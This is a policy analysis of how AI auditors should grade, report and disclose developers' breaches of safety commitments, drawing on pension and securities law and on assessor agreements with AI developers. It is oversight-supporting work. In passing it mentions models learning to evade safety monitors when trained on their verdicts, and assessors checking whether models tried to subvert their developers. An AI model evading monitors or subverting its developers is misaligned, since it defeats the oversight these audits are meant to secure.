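Most auditors would rate (a) green, as the Pensions Regulator does when a scheme obtains its audited accounts two months late because it has changed advisers. An auditor could still argue for amber, because outside researchers most need a model card in the first weeks after a release. Illinois will also require developers to publish a transparency report by deployment, and a model card can serve as that report, so a late card could break the law as well as the developer's commitment. If the developer had held the card back because it contained embarrassing results, the breach would be red.

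Auditors would probably disagree most about (b). One might call the delay harmless because the model passed, while another might judge the effect by the risk at the time, when nobody knew whether the model could attack the company's own systems. The second approach is better, since the purpose of the test was to find out before anyone used the model. The Pensions Regulator's list of significant effects also includes a failure to identify and manage risks properly. The two auditors might also disagree about the cause. A scheduling mistake would support amber, but a manager who knowingly skipped the test to save time would make the breach red.

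In (c), an auditor could justify an amber rating by describing the update as a teething problem and pointing out that nobody copied the weights. The Pensions Regulator does not usually consider an isolated incident material, though it tells reporters to consider how severe the effect was. But two months is a long time for a developer not to notice that a control on its most valuable asset has stopped working. Because the board did not know, the directors are less likely to have chosen to break the promise, but their ignorance is also evidence of poor governance. Most auditors would probably report this breach even if they disagreed about its colour.

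The rating of (d) depends on who knew what. If a press officer wrote the statement in good faith and only a security engineer knew about the missing control, the developer may have been disorganised rather than dishonest. The engrossed Illinois act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It also prohibits only "materially" false statements about compliance, so a lie about the late model card in (a) might be lawful. Under the pensions scheme, that lie would be rated red even though the late card was rated green. The pensions approach is sounder because an executive who lies about a minor breach presumably thinks the truth would matter to someone, which is the reasoning the SEC's staff apply to small deliberate errors.

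The test based on material modifications would treat (a) as minor and (b) and (c) as material. It would not help with (d), because a false statement is not a change in how the developer manages risk.

A statute could set a short list of breaches that auditors must always report, containing false statements and missing controls on model weights, and apply the four factors to all other breaches. British *master trusts*, which are pension schemes shared by many employers, already face similar rules. The Pensions Regulator's *Now Pensions regulatory intervention report* describes a list of significant events that they must report, such as system failures that seriously affect data or services, alongside the general duty to report breaches.

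### How many reports an authority can use

The right threshold also depends on how many reports the authority can examine. Suppose each year auditors find 60 deviations, 6 of them serious, and the attorney general's office has enough staff to examine 10 reports. The office cannot tell which are serious until it examines them, so it picks 10 at random.

If auditors report all 60 breaches in a year, 6 of them serious, and the office checks 10 at random, it finds 1 serious breach on average (10 × 6/60) and none in nearly one year in three. A middle threshold might let through 5 serious breaches and 10 minor ones, and the office would then find about 3.3 serious breaches on average (10 × 5/15). With a high threshold that lets through 2 serious breaches and no minor ones, the office would find both but would not learn of the other 4 serious breaches.

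The middle threshold is best in this example, but the best choice depends on how many reports an authority can examine. If the office could examine only 3 reports, it would find 1 serious breach on average under the middle threshold and 2 under the high one. Reporting everything would be better than the middle threshold only if the office could examine more than 50 reports.

The ranking changes if auditors grade their reports by severity and the office starts with the most serious. With perfect grades, the office would find all 6 serious breaches if auditors reported everything, 5 under the middle threshold and 2 under the high one. But an auditor who could grade perfectly could also apply a perfect threshold, so this comparison overstates the advantage of reporting everything.

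A more realistic assumption is that auditors grade breaches about as well as they apply thresholds. The top grade would then contain the 2 serious breaches that pass the high threshold. The middle grade would contain the other 3 serious breaches and the 10 minor ones that pass the middle threshold, and the bottom grade 1 serious breach and 44 minor ones. The office would read both top-grade reports and 8 of the 13 middle-grade ones, finding on average 2 + 8 × 3/13, or about 3.8, serious breaches.

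| What auditors report | Number of reports | Serious breaches found without grades | With realistic grades | With perfect grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60 | 1 | 3.8 | 6 |
| Breaches above a middle threshold | 15 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5 |
| Breaches above a high threshold | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With realistic grades, the office finds as many serious breaches under the middle threshold as it does when auditors report everything, because it never gets to the reports with the lowest grade. The other 45 reports would take auditors time to write and developers time to answer. A middle threshold with grades is therefore the best choice here, and a drafter need not worry much about setting it slightly too low.

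Auditors who feared a penalty for rating a breach too low might give every breach the top grade. The office would again have to pick reports at random, much like the government in Takáts's model that receives a report on every transaction. A statute could prevent this by requiring each auditor to rank its findings from most to least serious. The office would then know which finding to examine first for each developer, though it could not compare one auditor's ranking with another's.

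### Repeated small breaches

A developer's fifth late model card in a year would be more worrying than its first. The Pensions Regulator treats several green breaches in a short period as amber. They may be red if they result from missing internal controls or the people responsible have made little effort to solve the problem. They may stay green if they have a single cause outside the managers' control, such as the brief absence of an important employee, and the managers have acted to prevent a recurrence.

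Financial auditors also have to add up small errors. The SEC's staff tell them to consider each misstatement separately and then all of them together, including any left over from earlier years. A company that materially overstates its revenue cannot excuse the error by overstating its expenses by the same amount. Likewise, an AI developer that skips one promised test should get no credit for running another twice as often as it promised.

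A statute needs to specify which breaches auditors should add together. Otherwise, they could judge each one alone, as India's money threshold lets them do with frauds. The statute could tell them to combine breaches that involve the same commitment, team or cause. A percentage can be useful because each release is a comparable chance to keep the same promise. Late cards for five releases out of six suggest that the developer has stopped taking the promise seriously, while five out of a hundred may be ordinary error. A rule based only on the number of breaches would penalise developers for releasing many models.

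Auditors can add up breaches only if someone has recorded them. Otherwise, an auditor that starts in June will not know about a minor breach that its predecessor found in March. Shropshire Council's scheme requires a record of green breaches even though nobody has to report them. An AI statute could similarly require auditors to keep a register of minor breaches and pass it to their successors. If a group of similar breaches became reportable, the auditor could cover them in one report. The UK charity regulators recommend that auditors who find many similar incidents ask about reporting them together.

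### Breaches already repaired

The Pensions Regulator does not normally consider a breach material if the people responsible promptly investigate it, correct both the breach and its causes, and tell affected members where appropriate. The main exception is a dishonest breach, which remains material even if it is corrected quickly and effectively.

The developer in the five-week case has met only part of this standard. Its monitoring now works, but it also needs to find out why the monitoring started late. If it found that its launch checklist omitted monitoring and corrected the checklist, the lapse might be green. If nobody investigated, monitoring could start late for the next model too, and the lapse would be at least amber.

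This leniency suits pensions better than AI. A pension scheme can often pay a late contribution or correct a miscalculated benefit and leave its members no worse off. An AI developer cannot take back stolen weights or go back and stop something an unmonitored model did last month. It may be able to search old logs for signs of misconduct by the model, which would at least show whether the lapse had consequences. A repair should therefore count in the developer's favour only if the developer has also checked, as far as it can, what happened while the safeguard was missing.

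A statute could lower a breach's rating by one step if the developer found and repaired it before the auditor raised it. An amber breach would become green and go into the register, and a red one would become amber, but a dishonest breach would stay red. This would give developers more reason to make repairs quickly. A repair made only after the auditor asks for the logs would not lower the rating, because it does not show that the developer's own controls work.

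The age of a repaired breach should not excuse it either. The UK charity regulators require auditors to report matters from earlier years that come to their attention, unless they find sufficient evidence that someone has already reported them. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could not escape a report because its previous auditor had missed the breach. If the developer in the five-week case had not noticed the lapse until the auditor compared the logs, it would get no reduction for monitoring that now works, and the attorney general would receive an amber report.

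## Whom to tell, in what order and how fast

An auditor should normally report a breach to the developer and an authority at the same time. The developer can then start repairs immediately but cannot stop the report. Choosing which authority to tell is harder, because the officials who can penalise a developer may not be able to judge a technical finding.

### Three orders of reporting

The best reason to tell the developer first is that only the developer can fix the breach. If one employee can copy the model weights unsupervised, for example, an attorney general cannot restore the missing control. The developer may also be able to correct a mistake by the auditor before it leads to a false accusation.

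But a developer that hears about a breach first has time to delete logs or threaten to end the auditor's contract. It might also apply subtler pressure by asking for a week to investigate, then another, until the breach looks old and the auditor has to explain its own delay.

If the auditor tells the authority first, officials can demand that the developer preserve its records before it learns what the auditor found. But the developer will take longer to fix the problem, and when the auditor is wrong, officials will open an investigation that a phone call to the developer would have prevented.

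If the auditor tells the developer and the authority at the same time, as British bank auditors normally do, the developer can begin repairs and has nothing to gain by asking the auditor to stay silent. The authority will receive some mistaken reports, but the auditor can withdraw them. The auditor may still have to ask the developer a few factual questions before it has grounds for a report, so a statute should limit how long this can take.

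A statute could combine the three orders:

- If the auditor finds an open security hole, it tells someone at the developer who can close it that day.
- Within three working days of having reason to believe that a reportable breach has occurred, it sends a short written notice to the developer and the authority.
- Within 30 days of the notice, it sends both a second report with its conclusion, the developer's reply and any repairs, much as South African auditors do.

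The three-day limit is arbitrary. The auditor should go to the authority first if it reasonably suspects that senior managers are responsible or that someone is destroying evidence.

### How securities lawyers report up the ladder

American securities lawyers must report misconduct to successively higher levels of the company, which is called *up-the-ladder reporting*. Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, required the SEC to set minimum standards for lawyers who represent public companies before it. Lee (2022) explains in *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI’s Corporate Governance* that Congress was concerned that these lawyers often served the executives who hired them instead of the company and its shareholders. AI auditors have a similar conflict of interest when the managers they check also choose them.

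The SEC's rules, known as Part 205, took effect in August 2003. The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003) sets out the steps:

1. A lawyer who becomes aware of evidence of a material violation must immediately tell the company's chief legal officer, or both that officer and the chief executive.
2. The chief legal officer must look into it and tell the lawyer either why there was no violation or what the company is doing about it.
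3. If the lawyer does not get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, the lawyer must go to the audit committee. If there is none, the lawyer goes to another committee of independent directors or, failing that, the full board.
4. If the response is still inadequate, the lawyer must explain why to the officers and directors who received the report.

The lawyer's duty ends there. A lawyer who reasonably believes that telling the two officers would be futile may go straight to the directors. The Metropolitan Corporate Counsel's *Litigator Responsibilities Under Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2005) gives the example of an implicated officer who might destroy evidence once warned.

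A company can also set up a legal compliance committee in advance, with at least three directors, none of them employees. A lawyer who reports to this committee does not have to judge the company's response. If the company fails to follow the committee's advice, the committee can notify the SEC but does not have to.

The definition of an appropriate response would be a poor model for AI. With the directors' consent, a company can have another lawyer review the evidence, and its response counts as appropriate if that lawyer advises that the company has a "colorable defense", one it could plausibly argue. An AI developer could often get such advice if its safety framework was ambiguous.

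Part 205 also lets lawyers give the SEC confidential information without the company's consent for three purposes. They may do so to prevent a material violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or investors, to stop the company from committing perjury or deceiving the SEC in its proceedings, or to remedy substantial injury from a violation that used their services. Critics said this would destroy clients' trust in their lawyers. The SEC replied that most states already allowed such disclosures and that it had seen no evidence of damage. This offers some reassurance that AI developers' staff would remain candid with auditors who can report the company, but the SEC cited no study that had looked for damage.

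The SEC dropped a proposal to make lawyers document their reports after critics objected that managers would speak less openly and that opponents could use the records in court. An AI statute should still require auditors to document theirs, because an authority can't enforce a three-day deadline without knowing when the auditor found the breach.

Reporting a breach up the ladder to the board is useful when the board does not know what its staff have done. It is not enough for AI auditors, because a developer's directors may prefer to keep the breach quiet. Auditors also have less reason than lawyers to keep a report inside the company, since a lawyer represents the client, while a compliance auditor is supposed to check the company on behalf of outsiders.

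### The "noisy withdrawal" proposal

In November 2002 the SEC proposed further steps for lawyers whose warnings the company had ignored. If a material violation was continuing or about to happen and was likely to cause substantial financial injury, an outside lawyer would have had to resign and tell the SEC within one business day that the resignation was for "professional considerations". The lawyer would also have had to disown any document filed with the SEC that they had helped prepare and believed might be materially false or misleading. In-house lawyers would have had to disown such documents but not resign. If the violation was over, these steps would have been optional.

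This became known as *noisy withdrawal*, because the lawyer would alert the SEC when leaving but not describe the violation. An AI auditor that resigned this way would at least make clear that the dispute was not about fees.

Most commenters opposed the proposal. The Association of the Bar of the City of New York argued that clients would exclude lawyers from sensitive meetings. Others said that the SEC lacked authority to impose the rule, or that the rule conflicted with state ethics rules and foreign law. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, answered that the American Bar Association's model rules and most states' standards already treated noisy withdrawal as compatible with confidentiality.

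The SEC postponed a decision, partly because Congress's 180-day deadline applied only to up-the-ladder reporting and many people wanted more time to comment. In a second release, also titled *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003), it suggested that the company instead disclose the lawyer's resignation publicly within two business days. The lawyer could have told the SEC if the company did not.

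Murdock (2003), a law professor who supported the original proposal, found this alternative acceptable because it might quiet objections about client confidences. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, still had concerns but strongly preferred it to the original. The SEC adopted neither version. In 2022 Lee, then an SEC commissioner, regretted that up-the-ladder reporting was the only standard the SEC had set under section 307.

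The objection about meetings applies to AI auditors too. But while a client does not have to invite its lawyer to a meeting, a statute can give an auditor a right to information. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work but did not mention staff. The U.S. House of Representatives bill also covers personnel and systems, which would make it harder for a developer to keep an auditor away from people who know about a breach.

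Noisy withdrawal would be a poor substitute for a report, because the authority would learn that something was wrong just as the auditor lost access to the evidence. It would work better as a backup. A developer could be required to tell the authority within two business days that its auditor had resigned or been dismissed. If the developer did not, the auditor would have to write to the authority.

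### Which authority should receive the report

A recipient needs to understand the report, keep it secure and be able to act on it. The table compares five candidates.

| Recipient | Understanding a technical report | Keeping it secure | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Would probably need to hire engineers or outside experts | Regularly handles confidential evidence | Can sue for penalties |
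| State emergency-management office | California's has begun to hire AI specialists | Illinois's must restrict access to some AI reports | Can alert other agencies; in Illinois, cannot sue over a broken framework |
| US Commerce Department, under the FRONTIER bill | Would depend on whom a new Under Secretary hired | Would have to create a secure way to submit assessors' reports | Could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk |
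| EU AI Office | Already receives model reports from developers that signed the Code of Practice | Must follow the AI Act's confidentiality rules | Can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
| Auditors' oversight board | Could judge the auditor's methods better than the developer's conduct | In finance, reads auditors' confidential files | Can discipline the auditor but not the developer |

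In a state where the main sanction is a fine, the attorney general is the obvious official for auditors to notify. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act. But an attorney general's lawyers may struggle to distinguish a serious gap in monitoring from a harmless one.

California's emergency-management office already receives AI incident reports and has hired Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* with Ziosi and others. That report treats how to sort incident information as one of the main decisions California has to make in implementing SB 53. But an office that deals with disasters may give little attention to a missed test that harmed nobody.

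The Commerce Department would have the strongest powers, but only if Congress passed the bill. It also promotes American business, so it might hesitate to restrict a leading developer. The AI Office is probably the best equipped of the existing authorities, though an American state cannot rely on it to enforce state law.

An auditors' oversight board should receive a copy of each report so that it could notice if one audit firm had never reported a breach and inspect that firm's files. The board should not be the only recipient, because it could not make a developer restore a missing safeguard.

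An American state would probably do best to have the auditor send one report to both a technical office, which would assess the finding, and the attorney general, who would decide whether to sue. The statute should also name an official who must reply to the auditor within a fixed period, such as ten days. Otherwise the report could be received and not acted on, as happened when Price Waterhouse warned the Bank of England about BCCI.

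Illinois would need to tighten its security rules before receiving such reports. Under its act, officials must limit access to reports about developers' internal use of models to staff who need them, but this rule does not cover audit reports. If a developer has not yet closed a security hole, the auditor should describe in the first notice how serious it is, but not how to exploit it.

### Developers answerable to several authorities

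A large developer may have to answer to California, New York, Illinois and the EU for the same conduct. If each created its own reporting duty, an auditor could have to file four forms by four deadlines for one breach. Legislatures could agree on a common form, which the auditor would send to every authority by the earliest deadline.

The FRONTIER bill would let state attorneys general who opted in sue under the federal law, but they would normally have to notify the US attorney general first. If the US attorney general sued first, a state could not sue the same developer over the same violation while that case was pending. If the state had sued first, its case would pause once the US attorney general sued.

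This would prevent duplicate penalties, but a slow federal case could delay a state that was ready to proceed. The federal government might also have different priorities. As Levi and colleagues note, Illinois passed its act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

Authorities also need permission to share reports. Illinois law lets officials pass reports of critical safety incidents to the federal government and other state agencies, but the provision does not mention audit reports. A statute should extend this permission to breach reports and designate a lead authority, so that offices don't each assume another is handling the matter.

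### When the public should learn

The public should not learn about a security hole while thieves could still use it. There is less reason to delay news of a missed test, and the least reason to delay news of a false statement about safety, because customers may rely on the statement until someone corrects it.

Publishing an auditor's first notice could also harm a developer that had done nothing wrong. The authority could wait for the second report and publish the finding once the developer had fixed the breach, or after 90 days if it had not. It would extend that limit only if publication would still help an attacker. The 90-day limit is arbitrary, but without some limit a developer could keep a breach secret by never fixing it.

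Illinois's planned annual report on AI safety will not fill this gap. From 2029 it will include anonymised totals for critical safety incidents, but it does not have to cover broken commitments that caused no incident.

### One missing control under four routes

Suppose that on day 0, a Monday, an auditor confirms that the two-person rule for copying model weights has been missing for two months, as in invented breach (c) above. This time, the developer did not notice the fault before the auditor did.

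The table assumes that the auditor delivers its annual report in Illinois on day 180, and that the copies of section 10A and the South African rule treat a missing control as reportable. In one case, the developer restores the control within two days of learning that it is missing. In the other, the developer refuses to restore it because it slows researchers down.

| Route | When an official knows if the developer repairs the control | When an official knows if the developer refuses | What the official receives |
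|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois as enacted | By day 210 | By day 210 | The audit report, with redactions by the developer |
| FRONTIER bill, IVO | By day 7 | By day 7, or day 3 if the risk is catastrophic and imminent | A detailed account, with recommended repairs |
| Section 10A copy | Never | By day 29 or 30, if the auditor writes to the board on day 28 | The developer's notice or, failing that, the auditor's report |
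| South African copy | Day 1 for the auditors' regulator; never for the attorney general | Day 1 for the auditors' regulator; after day 31 for the attorney general | A first report, then a second with the auditor's conclusion |

In Illinois, a model's weights could stay exposed for seven months before an official heard anything. Even then, the official might learn little, because the developer may redact details to protect its cybersecurity. The duty to report critical safety incidents would not help, because under the Illinois General Assembly's final text, even the theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

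The IVO has seven days to file a supplement, starting when it decides that one of the bill's triggers applies. Suppose the developer told the Under Secretary in its last report that any copying needed two approvals. If the IVO decides on day 0 that this is no longer accurate, it must file by day 7. The developer then has a week to tell the IVO how it will respond, and the IVO has another week to judge that response. The developer must send the response and the IVO's judgment to the Under Secretary by day 28.

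This route is less reliable if the developer restores the control before the IVO decides, because the developer could argue that its statement is accurate again. If no trigger applied, the Under Secretary might have to wait up to six months for the next regular report.

Under the rule copied from section 10A, the auditor would tell management on day 0, and the matter would end if the developer fixed the problem promptly. If the developer refused, the timing would depend on how long the auditor waited before writing to the board. The table uses a wait of four weeks.

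Copying the South African rule would inform an official fastest, but it could also delay the repair. An auditor that reported on day 1 could wait until day 4 to notify the board, leaving the weights exposed in the meantime. If the developer restored the control by the second report on day 31, the auditors' regulator would not have to tell the attorney general.

Under the combined rule proposed above, the auditor would alert the developer on day 0 and send written notice to the developer, the attorney general and the technical office by day 3. The developer could restore the control by day 2, and officials would still learn that the developer had gone two months without it.

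## Resolving conflicts with confidentiality

An auditor who tells an attorney general that a control on model weights was missing will almost certainly reveal something it promised the developer it would keep secret. Most secrets in an audit justify keeping details from the public, but few justify keeping a breach from the authority. A statute can override the contract terms that protect these secrets. The terms that AI developers have published for outside assessors deal mostly with what assessors may publish and leave unclear what they may tell a government.

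### What each kind of secret justifies

| What the auditor knows | Keep it from the public? | Keep it from the authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as a training method | Yes, though the auditor can usually describe the breach without them | No |
| Details that would help an attacker | Yes, at least until the developer fixes the weakness | No, but send them only through a secure channel and only when officials need them |
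| Customer data | Yes | Yes, unless the data are the evidence |
| Legally privileged advice | Yes | Yes for the advice, no for the underlying facts |
| Classified information | Yes | Yes for officials without clearance, no for those who have it |
| What staff say in confidence | Yes for the speaker's name, no for facts the auditor has confirmed | Yes for the name at first, no for the facts |

Trade secrets lose their value if a competitor learns them, but an attorney general is not a competitor. A public report is harder to write. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to how risky its model is. Suppose a developer promised never to train a model on the verdicts of its safety monitor, because the model might learn to avoid detection,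 and an auditor finds that the developer did so anyway. Disclosing the breach would reveal something about the training method, but a public report could still state which promise the developer broke and when, and leave out how the training worked.

Attorney-client privilege covers what a client and its lawyer say to each other but not the facts they discuss, as the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). If an engineer told the developer's lawyers that monitoring had started five weeks late, the auditor could not demand the lawyers' memo of that conversation, but it could find the delay in the deployment logs and report it.

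Classified information is the one category that a state cannot deal with alone. A developer may hold some if, for example, it works with a federal agency to test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The auditor should send the classified part of its report to a federal official with the right clearance, and tell the state in unclassified terms that it has done so.

Employees who speak in confidence usually need their names protected more than what they said. An authority that decides to sue may need them as witnesses, so an auditor should not promise permanent anonymity. The auditor can promise to withhold a name unless the employee agrees to its disclosure or a court orders it.

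### What Anthropic agreed with METR

Anthropic and OpenAI at first wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to the Reuters story. Anthropic later gave up much of that control. In October 2026 it announced that six staff from the AI evaluator METR had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, without revealing the missing text. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the redaction categories include customer data, privileged information and certain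 details of model architecture.

METR's tier is the highest of three. In the lowest, organisations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Organisations in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR's tier adds employee-like access.

The same three categories are also mostly off limits to METR's team. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. A statute that required METR as an organisation to report would therefore have to let the embedded team do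 so without clearing the report with colleagues who are not allowed to read it.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the regulator and can tell it everything, but the public learns very little. METR's team doesn't work for a regulator and can tell the public a good deal.

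METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of Anthropic's risk report containing five passages that were absent from the public version and that METR could not publish. METR tried to mark which conclusions relied on nonpublic evidence, so that readers could see which ones they had to take on trust. An auditor could do the same in the public version of a breach report.

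### What OpenAI's assessors may disclose

OpenAI has published more of its contract wording, though from an earlier period. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from agreements with organisations that tested models before release. Under one agreement, the tester's own work product and the agreement's terms are OpenAI's confidential information, and the tester must submit any publication for written approval.

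Another excerpt lets the recipient of confidential information make disclosures "required by law or court order". A tester bound by that agreement who found the five-week lapse could report it if a statute required it to. If the statute merely permitted reporting, the exception would not apply, and the tester could breach its contract by writing to the attorney general. This is a strong practical argument for a duty to report, or at least for a permission that expressly overrides contracts.

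The exception applies only if the tester tries to limit the disclosure and have it treated confidentially, and allows OpenAI "to participate in the proceeding". OpenAI could argue that the last condition entitles it to advance notice of a report, which would be a serious problem if the auditor suspected senior managers of destroying evidence. The excerpt from the first agreement contains no exception for legal requirements, though the full contract may.

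OpenAI's policy on raising concerns prohibits employees from revealing trade secrets but explicitly preserves their right to make protected disclosures, and it lists the SEC and the California attorney general's office among the relevant agencies. Outside assessors would benefit from the same exception in their contracts.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can publish their findings, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo has described its terms in the most detail, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

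Apollo also agreed not to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an engineer may misremember or pass on a rumour. It works well when records exist. If an engineer told Apollo that monitoring had started late, Apollo could check the logs and publish without an attestation. But the rule works badly when only people know about the breach, for example because a manager told staff aloud to skip a test. OpenAI could then decline to attest, and the public would learn only that there was something OpenAI would not confirm. Apollo describes the rule as covering publication, so it is unclear whether Apollo could tell an attorney general what the engineer said.

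OpenAI can also limit what assessors learn. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), the company can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees, and must keep a record of formal conversations. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and can choose which staff they speak to. Employees may be guarded in recorded conversations, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information.

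Apollo and OpenAI were already arguing about access in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised and was treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

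A reporting duty would have limited effect on these four engagements anyway because, as Mowshowitz points out, none of them examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor might still come across a breach. Apollo, for example, is checking whether models tried to subvert their developers during internal use, so it would probably notice if five weeks of monitoring records were missing.

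The published terms of the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements do not mention reporting findings to a government. An assessor that may publish a finding can presumably also send it to officials, but nothing in those terms would let it include the redacted passages. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has said its assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, but OpenAI's published terms do not promise the White House an unredacted report.

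### Laws that override a promise of secrecy

British and EU legislators resolved the same conflict for financial auditors with a *safe harbour*, a rule that a report made in good faith breaks no duty of confidence. Under section 342 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act, an auditor who gives the regulator information in good faith, and reasonably believes it is relevant to the regulator's functions, does not contravene "any duty to which he is subject". This applies whether or not the regulator asked for the information. Under Article 12 of the EU's audit regulation, a good-faith report of the matters listed there breaches no contractual or legal restriction on disclosure. The British version is safer for auditors unsure whether they must report a problem, because it also covers relevant information that they did not have to report.

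American law instead bars private lawsuits against an auditor over any finding, conclusion or statement in a section 10A report. An AI statute could both lift the duty of confidence and prevent the developer from suing the auditor over a finding that proves mistaken.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives individuals immunity under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. An auditor's employee could therefore tell the state's attorney general how a developer had broken its framework, even if the explanation included a secret training method.

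This immunity has three gaps for AI auditing. It protects individuals and does not mention audit firms. It refers to trade secret law, so a developer could still try to sue for breach of contract. And it would not cover a report that a developer had broken a voluntary promise, unless the breach also violated a law, such as a ban on deceiving customers.

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding an individual's communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined the contractor KBR $130,000 under this rule. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could face discipline if they discussed the matter without its legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no case in which KBR had used the statement to stop a report, but the wording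 alone broke the rule.

Rule 21F-17 could apply to an AI developer that misled investors about its safety practices. For most breaches, the rule is more useful as a model for state law. A state could prohibit any contract term that stops an auditor or its staff from writing to the attorney general about a suspected breach, and the attorney general could act against such a term before it had kept anyone from reporting.

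The strongest judicial support for treating auditors differently from other advisers comes from *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984). The Internal Revenue Service was examining the tax returns of the oil company Amerada Hess and demanded working papers in which Arthur Young, the company's auditor, had assessed how much more tax the company might owe. A lower court had created a protection for such papers, comparable to the one for material lawyers prepare for a trial.

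The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that protection. It reasoned that a lawyer is a client's confidential adviser and advocate, while an auditor who certifies a public company's accounts acts as a "public watchdog" and owes loyalty to creditors, shareholders and the investing public. The Court also doubted that companies would become less candid, because an auditor who received too little information could refuse to give a clean opinion.

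The decision applies well to a compliance auditor under the Illinois act, who checks a developer for the benefit of outsiders, but much less well to an assessor hired to give private advice. It also does not establish a duty to report, because Arthur Young had to answer an official demand rather than volunteer information. The Court's answer on candour is weaker for AI as well, because a public company suffers badly without a clean audit opinion, whereas a developer that cannot get a clean safety audit may still be able to sell its models.

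### Audits commissioned through lawyers

If a developer's law firm hired the auditor, the developer could cite American cases that extend attorney-client privilege to experts who help a lawyer advise a client. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court applied the privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's financial affairs. But the court said the privilege does not apply if the client wants the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's.

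A compulsory compliance audit should fail that test. The developer commissions it because a statute requires an independent opinion, the auditor writes the report at least partly for publication, and the law firm would do no more than sign the contract.

Litigation over Capital One's 2019 data breach supports this conclusion. The bank's lawyers had commissioned a report on the breach from the security company Mandiant, and the bank argued that the report was protected because it was prepared for litigation. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and the court was not persuaded that the report would have been much different without the prospect of lawsuits. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

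Internal investigations are easier to protect from disclosure. A trial judge ordered Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR) to produce records of an internal fraud investigation because the company had conducted it to comply with federal contracting rules. In 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, holding that privilege can apply if obtaining legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of an investigation, even if regulations required the company to have a compliance programme.

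A developer could therefore probably protect an internal review of its safety framework by having its lawyers run it to give legal advice. The auditor would then lose access to the review's record of breaches already repaired. It could still use the logs and interview staff, but it would have to find those breaches itself.

A developer also has reason not to share privileged documents voluntarily, because showing them to an outsider can end the privilege against everyone, including people suing the company. A federal statute lets a bank give privileged documents to its supervisor without losing the privilege against other parties. A similar rule for disclosures to AI auditors and authorities would remove one of the developer's better reasons to refuse, though it would not force the developer to hand anything over.

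### Redaction in Illinois and the FRONTIER bill

| Report | Grounds for redaction | Who outside the developer gets the full text | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Include the developer's cybersecurity | The auditor | The audit clause names nobody |
| FRONTIER bill, compliance audit | Trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The auditor and the Under Secretary | The bill names nobody |
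| FRONTIER bill, IVO assessment | The same, except compliance with other laws, plus personal privacy | The IVO and the Under Secretary, and the US attorney general on request | The Under Secretary |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Narrow categories fixed in advance | METR | No outside judge, but METR may object publicly |

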